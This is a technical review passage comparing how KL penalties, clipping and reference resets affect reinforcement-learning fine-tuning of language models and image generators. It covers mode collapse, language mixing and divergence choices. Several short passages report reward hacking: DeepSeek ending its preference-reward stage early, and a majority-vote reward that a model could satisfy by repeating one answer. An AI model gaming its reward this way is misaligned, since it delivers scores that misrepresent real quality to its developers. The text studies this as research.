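DeepSeek-R1's clipping range of ε = 10 puts the lower limit on the probability ratio at −9, which no ratio can reach, so clipping restrained only very large increases. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained its 32-billion-parameter model with neither a KL penalty nor effective clipping, and training still stayed stable for about 1,200 steps. The small arithmetic model described earlier had similarly little restraint and collapsed within 800 steps. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 8,192 answers per update, and a batch that large leaves much less random error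 in the gradient.

### Resetting the reference in language models

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already included resets. In its iterative version of the method, each round retrains the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of the earlier data, and makes the current policy the new reference. This fits the argument of Liu, Chen and colleagues well. A reward model that has learned from the current policy's outputs should be accurate near that policy, so the reference can move there too.

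R1-Zero's resets have a different purpose, since a rule-based scorer never needs retraining. DeepSeek explains that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400. By the result of Zhu and colleagues described earlier, 26 fully optimised rounds at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to a single frozen reference with β of about 0.00004. Real rounds stop far short of the optimum, but the resets still weaken the pull toward the base model. The penalty limited how fast R1-Zero moved but did little to tie it to that model, so DeepSeek's use of the term was closer to its successors' removal of it than the formulas suggest.

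Other researchers use resets to recover a failing run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that continuing one run with the same settings led to a sudden fall in its validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL from the reference jumped. Replacing the reference and clearing the optimiser's stored state restored stability, but because both were done at the same time, we can't tell which change was responsible.

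For image generators, GARDO's resets also sped up learning, but image quality and variety slowly declined over a longer run. The text experiments mostly measure accuracy, so a similar decline in how the answers read could go unnoticed.

### What a correct answer leaves unprotected

Several of these teams did notice such losses. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, even though DeepSeek trained it with a KL term. In preliminary runs, Mistral's model mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The text still made sense, but users wouldn't want it. The DAPO researchers often found gibberish and repeated words in overlong answers.

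DeepSeek and Mistral addressed language mixing through rewards and training data rather than a stronger KL penalty. DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency steadily deteriorated without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in one language. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek also rewrote a set of R1-Zero's solutions into readable prose and trained on those before any reinforcement learning.

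Models trained this way kept a surprising amount of their other abilities, given how little these rewards measure. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.3 for its base model, and 74.4 against 55.1 on a harder version. Some of that gain may come from reasoning before answering rather than from new knowledge, but training without the KL penalty clearly hadn't erased what the model knew. Mistral reports that training on text alone preserved or improved its model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions.

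Language models probably keep their abilities without a KL penalty because a correct answer depends on most of them. If a model's grammar, arithmetic or memory of earlier steps breaks down, it gets fewer answers right, and training corrects the damage. The choice between English and Chinese hardly affects correctness, so the reward does little to stop the language from changing. If this explanation is right, a property that isn't directly rewarded survives KL-free training to the extent that the reward depends on it. Dropping the penalty should then cause trouble for images, because a GenEval score hardly depends on how the picture looks apart from the requested objects.

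### Does reaching a high score require moving far?

The case for removal starts from the distance that the model has to travel. R1-Zero learned to write hundreds or thousands of words of working before it answered, with checks and changes of approach along the way. A penalty on distance from a model that rarely writes like this opposes the very behaviour the trainer wants. (When the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward at every word, as PPO usually does, longer answers also accumulate more of it. DeepSeek suggests that this may stop answers from growing.)

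An image generator takes the same number of denoising steps and produces the same size of image after training as before. Users want the number of clocks to match the prompt, but they usually want the lighting, texture and range of styles unchanged. The base SD3.5-M could already solve most GenEval prompts some of the time, and the model trained with the KL penalty still learned new spatial arrangements.

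Distance from the reference model matters for some image tasks, such as the GARDO team's counting test, where a penalty of β = 0.04 nearly halved the score. But longer runs on GenEval suggest that much of this kind of gap arises because the penalty slows learning. So the first step of the argument is a stronger reason to use a light penalty on images, or to train for longer, than to drop the penalty.

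DAPO's version of the step has a further problem, which is that a model can move far without every part of the movement being useful. A reasoning model needs to write longer answers, but it doesn't need to switch languages halfway through. Both changes add to the KL, so the penalty discourages both. Text developers could drop the penalty and fix the language mixing separately because the side effects were few and easy to name. It is much harder to write a rule for when an image looks worse.

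### Is an image checker hard to fool?

Liu, Chen and colleagues' second step requires a scorer that stays accurate however much training changes the model. Open-Reasoner-Zero's scorer nearly meets this requirement. A short program extracts the final answer, checks whether it is mathematically equal to the reference answer, and returns 1 or 0. An unusual style of reasoning cannot make a wrong answer equal to the right one, though a model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

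GenEval and OCR rewards are rule-based in a weaker sense. Comparing three clocks with four is exact, but a neural network has to find the clocks first, and for OCR another has to read the letters. Those networks learned from existing pictures, so they can become less reliable as the generator's images change. The purple bears and brown oranges described earlier show how much a score can depend on the detector's categories. Unfamiliar images are therefore still a concern, as they are with a learned preference score, but here they can cause errors in detection or reading, before the rule is applied.

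A bigger problem than a reward that can be fooled is one that is exact but covers very little of what users value. Image quality fell when Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval without the KL term, and this could have happened even if the detector had judged every count and colour correctly.

Images also differ from maths answers in how much of the output matters to the user. Someone who asks for the value of an integral mostly wants the number and can skip the working, but a picture of four clocks includes a background that the user sees too. The generator's equivalent of working is a series of partly denoised images that nobody sees, but the features GenEval doesn't check are in the finished image.

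Language-model researchers also keep the KL term when a text reward is easy to fool. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains on questions with no known answer by treating the most common answer among the model's own attempts as correct, so a model could earn full reward by giving the same answer every time. The method applies the reward signal and the KL term only to the reasoning, not to the words of the answer. The paper proves that the KL penalty for abandoning proper reasoning grows with the length of the reasoning, provided that abandoning it changes a fixed fraction of the words. With a small β, the penalty could still be too small to outweigh the reward.

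DeepSeek's experience with learned rewards also supports this. In the second stage of R1's training, it scored general answers with models of human preference, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one plot, the preference reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls. This stage kept most of the first stage's settings, which included a KL penalty with β = 0.001, so a penalty that weak probably wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

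DanceGRPO drops the term mainly while training on learned preference scores, the case where Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument would keep it. Xue and colleagues' reason, that they saw little difference in performance, therefore has no support from the language-model literature. Dropping the term still has some justification, because a preference score at least responds to how the image looks. Although a learned reward can be easier to exploit than a rule, it can also leave less of an image's appearance unprotected.

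### Does the anchor cost more than it protects?

In text, Hu and colleagues found that models learned more slowly and scored worse with the penalty, and that the visible damage without it was small enough to repair with an extra reward. The results for SD3.5-M trained on GenEval instead favour keeping the penalty, because the penalised model eventually caught up with the unpenalised one and kept its image quality.

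Dropping the reference model can also save less memory with image generators than with language models. A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter language model takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Image developers who train LoRA adapters don't need a second copy, but the KL penalty still requires extra forward passes, so Mistral's objection to the memory and compute a reference model uses applies only partly to images.

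### A perfect checker would not protect variety

The argument for removal assumes that the KL term is there to guard against bad rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) identifies a second purpose, which is to keep the model's outputs varied. If training maximises reward alone, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even when the reward is exactly right. In language models, this collapse makes the text less fluent and less varied. A better checker therefore removes only one of the two reasons for the penalty.

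Mode collapse matters more for image generators than for language models solving maths problems, because one good solution may be all a user needs, while someone who asks for four pictures of a mountain village usually wants four different ones. Collapse also hurts language models during training, since a model that always tries the same approach stops discovering others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the problem as still pervasive in training with checkable answers.

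A KL term may do little to prevent collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best penalised model gives every possible output some probability and concludes that it can't collapse, but that probability can be very small. At β = 0.001 on the raw reward, if an output scores 0.1 less than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) even titled a paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

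*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a small β can cause collapse even among equally good answers. The ideal model would give only correct answers, in the proportions of the base model. Real networks often can't represent that distribution exactly, so training has to choose among imperfect substitutes. Suppose that the base model is right half the time, and compare two models that the network can represent:

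| Model | Accuracy | KL from base | Objective at β = 0.04 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied correct answers, some mistakes | 0.970 | 0.7 | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| One kind of answer, almost no mistakes | 0.999 | 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.994 |

The varied model does better at β = 0.04 and the narrow one at β = 0.001, with the switch at about 0.0074. (The invented figures measure β against the raw reward, so standardising the reward would shift that point.) The paper calls its conclusion a qualitative prediction, and its analysis concerns models that write one word at a time. But an image generator is also an imperfect network, and the comparison doesn't depend on words. If the prediction holds for images, a very light KL term could fail to protect variety even when a GenEval reward scores all correct images equally.

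Some researchers have tried to fix the KL term by replacing the usual reverse KL with a different measure of distance. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs rather than the trained model's, so it penalises lost variety much more heavily. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses forward KL, or a mixture of the two called Jensen–Shannon divergence, to limit the loss of diversity. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) also favours forward KL, arguing that reverse KL confines a model to reasoning the reference can already produce. The spatial relations that SD3.5-M learned under a reverse KL penalty suggest that this limit is less restrictive than the argument implies.

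*Beyond Mode Collapse* calls forward KL impractical because its target is the ideal reward-weighted distribution, which is hard to sample from. This doesn't contradict the other two papers, which use a frozen reference model that is easy to sample from.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more radical fix, which scales the reward by the inverse of the outcome's probability. The KL term then no longer has to counteract collapse and only keeps the model near its reference. This is still difficult to apply to flow models because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute.

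### Words can lose randomness, denoising steps can't

A language model chooses each word, or token, from a list of probabilities, and training can change how spread out those probabilities are. For such a model the KL penalty has two parts:

−KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π_θ + average of log π_ref over the outputs of π_θ

The first part rewards the model for staying random, and the second for choosing what the reference would choose. Dropping the penalty removes both.

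The DAPO researchers saw entropy fall quickly in early runs of plain PPO and GRPO, until some groups of answers were nearly identical. Clipping usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. The researchers raised the limit to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room, and entropy recovered. Mistral made the same change and adjusted the limit between 1.26 and 1.28 during training to keep entropy steady.

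After removing the KL term, language-model researchers protected variety by raising the clipping limit, but this doesn't work for flow-matching generators. Their noise schedule makes the entropy part of the formula constant, so the KL term can only hold the mean in place, and a higher clipping limit can't stop different noise from leading to the same picture.

The penalties also behave differently in practice. GRPO for language estimates the KL from the sampled token as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the gradient of this estimate depends on r, whereas the gradient of the true reverse KL depends on log r. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.01, then r is 50. When the current model samples that token, GRPO adds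 49β to its advantage, while reverse KL would add 3.9β. Averaged over a fresh batch, GRPO's version follows the gradient of forward KL. The original language-model penalty therefore already pushed up the probability of tokens that the current model had come to underweight relative to the reference, as long as they still appeared in the samples.

For a single denoising step from a given noisy image, forward and reverse KL are equal because the two models' step distributions are Gaussians with the same variance. To get the benefit of forward KL, a flow trainer would have to compare the models along paths that the reference model generated, which means producing extra images or storing them in advance.

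### Image generators that choose tokens

Some image generators build a picture by choosing codes from a fixed vocabulary, one after another, so they can lose entropy as a language model does, but people judge the result as an image. In *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained two of these generators, Janus-7B and LlamaGen, on the preference score HPS-v2.1. They compared reverse KL, forward KL and JS divergence, keeping the rest of each model's training the same.

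In their method, each divergence subtracts β·f′(w) from a token's advantage, where w is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference. The table gives f′(w) for a token whose probability has halved, stayed the same, or doubled.

| Divergence | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Forward KL | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
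| JS | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Chiang and colleagues prefer JS partly because it leaves a token alone when its probability has not changed, while reverse KL subtracts a constant from the token's advantage. But adding the same constant to every advantage changes only the gradient's random error, not its average. The penalty restrains the model through the difference in f′ between the columns. From w = 0.5 to w = 2, f′ rises by 1.39 for reverse KL and by 0.69 for JS, exactly half as much. If all three runs used the same coefficient, as the set-up suggests, the JS penalty was also about half as strong.

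The next table averages the published scores over three sets of test prompts. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, so a higher value means more variety.

| Model and divergence | HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-7B, reverse KL | 0.2812 | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Janus-7B, forward KL | 0.2817 | 1.001 | 0.435 |
| Janus-7B, JS | 0.2821 | 1.012 | 0.435 |
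| LlamaGen, reverse KL | 0.2553 | −0.069 | 0.563 |
| LlamaGen, forward KL | 0.2509 | −0.114 | 0.546 |
| LlamaGen, JS | 0.2556 | −0.057 | 0.552 |

On both models, JS gave the highest reward and reverse KL gave the most variety. Lightening the penalty would also raise reward and reduce variety, whatever the penalty's shape. Most of the differences are tiny, and the tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs. Other measures of variety rank the three penalties differently. On Janus-7B, for example, JS had the highest pixel entropy on two of the three prompt sets. Chiang and colleagues conclude that JS gives the best balance, but a run with reverse KL at half the coefficient could have shown whether the penalty's shape matters.

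Forward KL did worse than its supporters in language modelling would expect. It had the lowest LPIPS on LlamaGen by a clear margin and showed no advantage on Janus-7B.

Every run in the study had some penalty, so it can't show what removing the term would do. The earlier AR-GRPO work, on the same kind of generator, found that a KL term helps balance quality and diversity. That fits the view that the decisive difference between text and images is what the reward covers, not whether the model picks tokens or denoises. A firmer test would be to train Janus-7B on the GenEval reward both with β at zero and with β above zero. If image quality fell without the penalty, as it did for SD3.5-M, the fixed noise of flow models couldn't be the cause.
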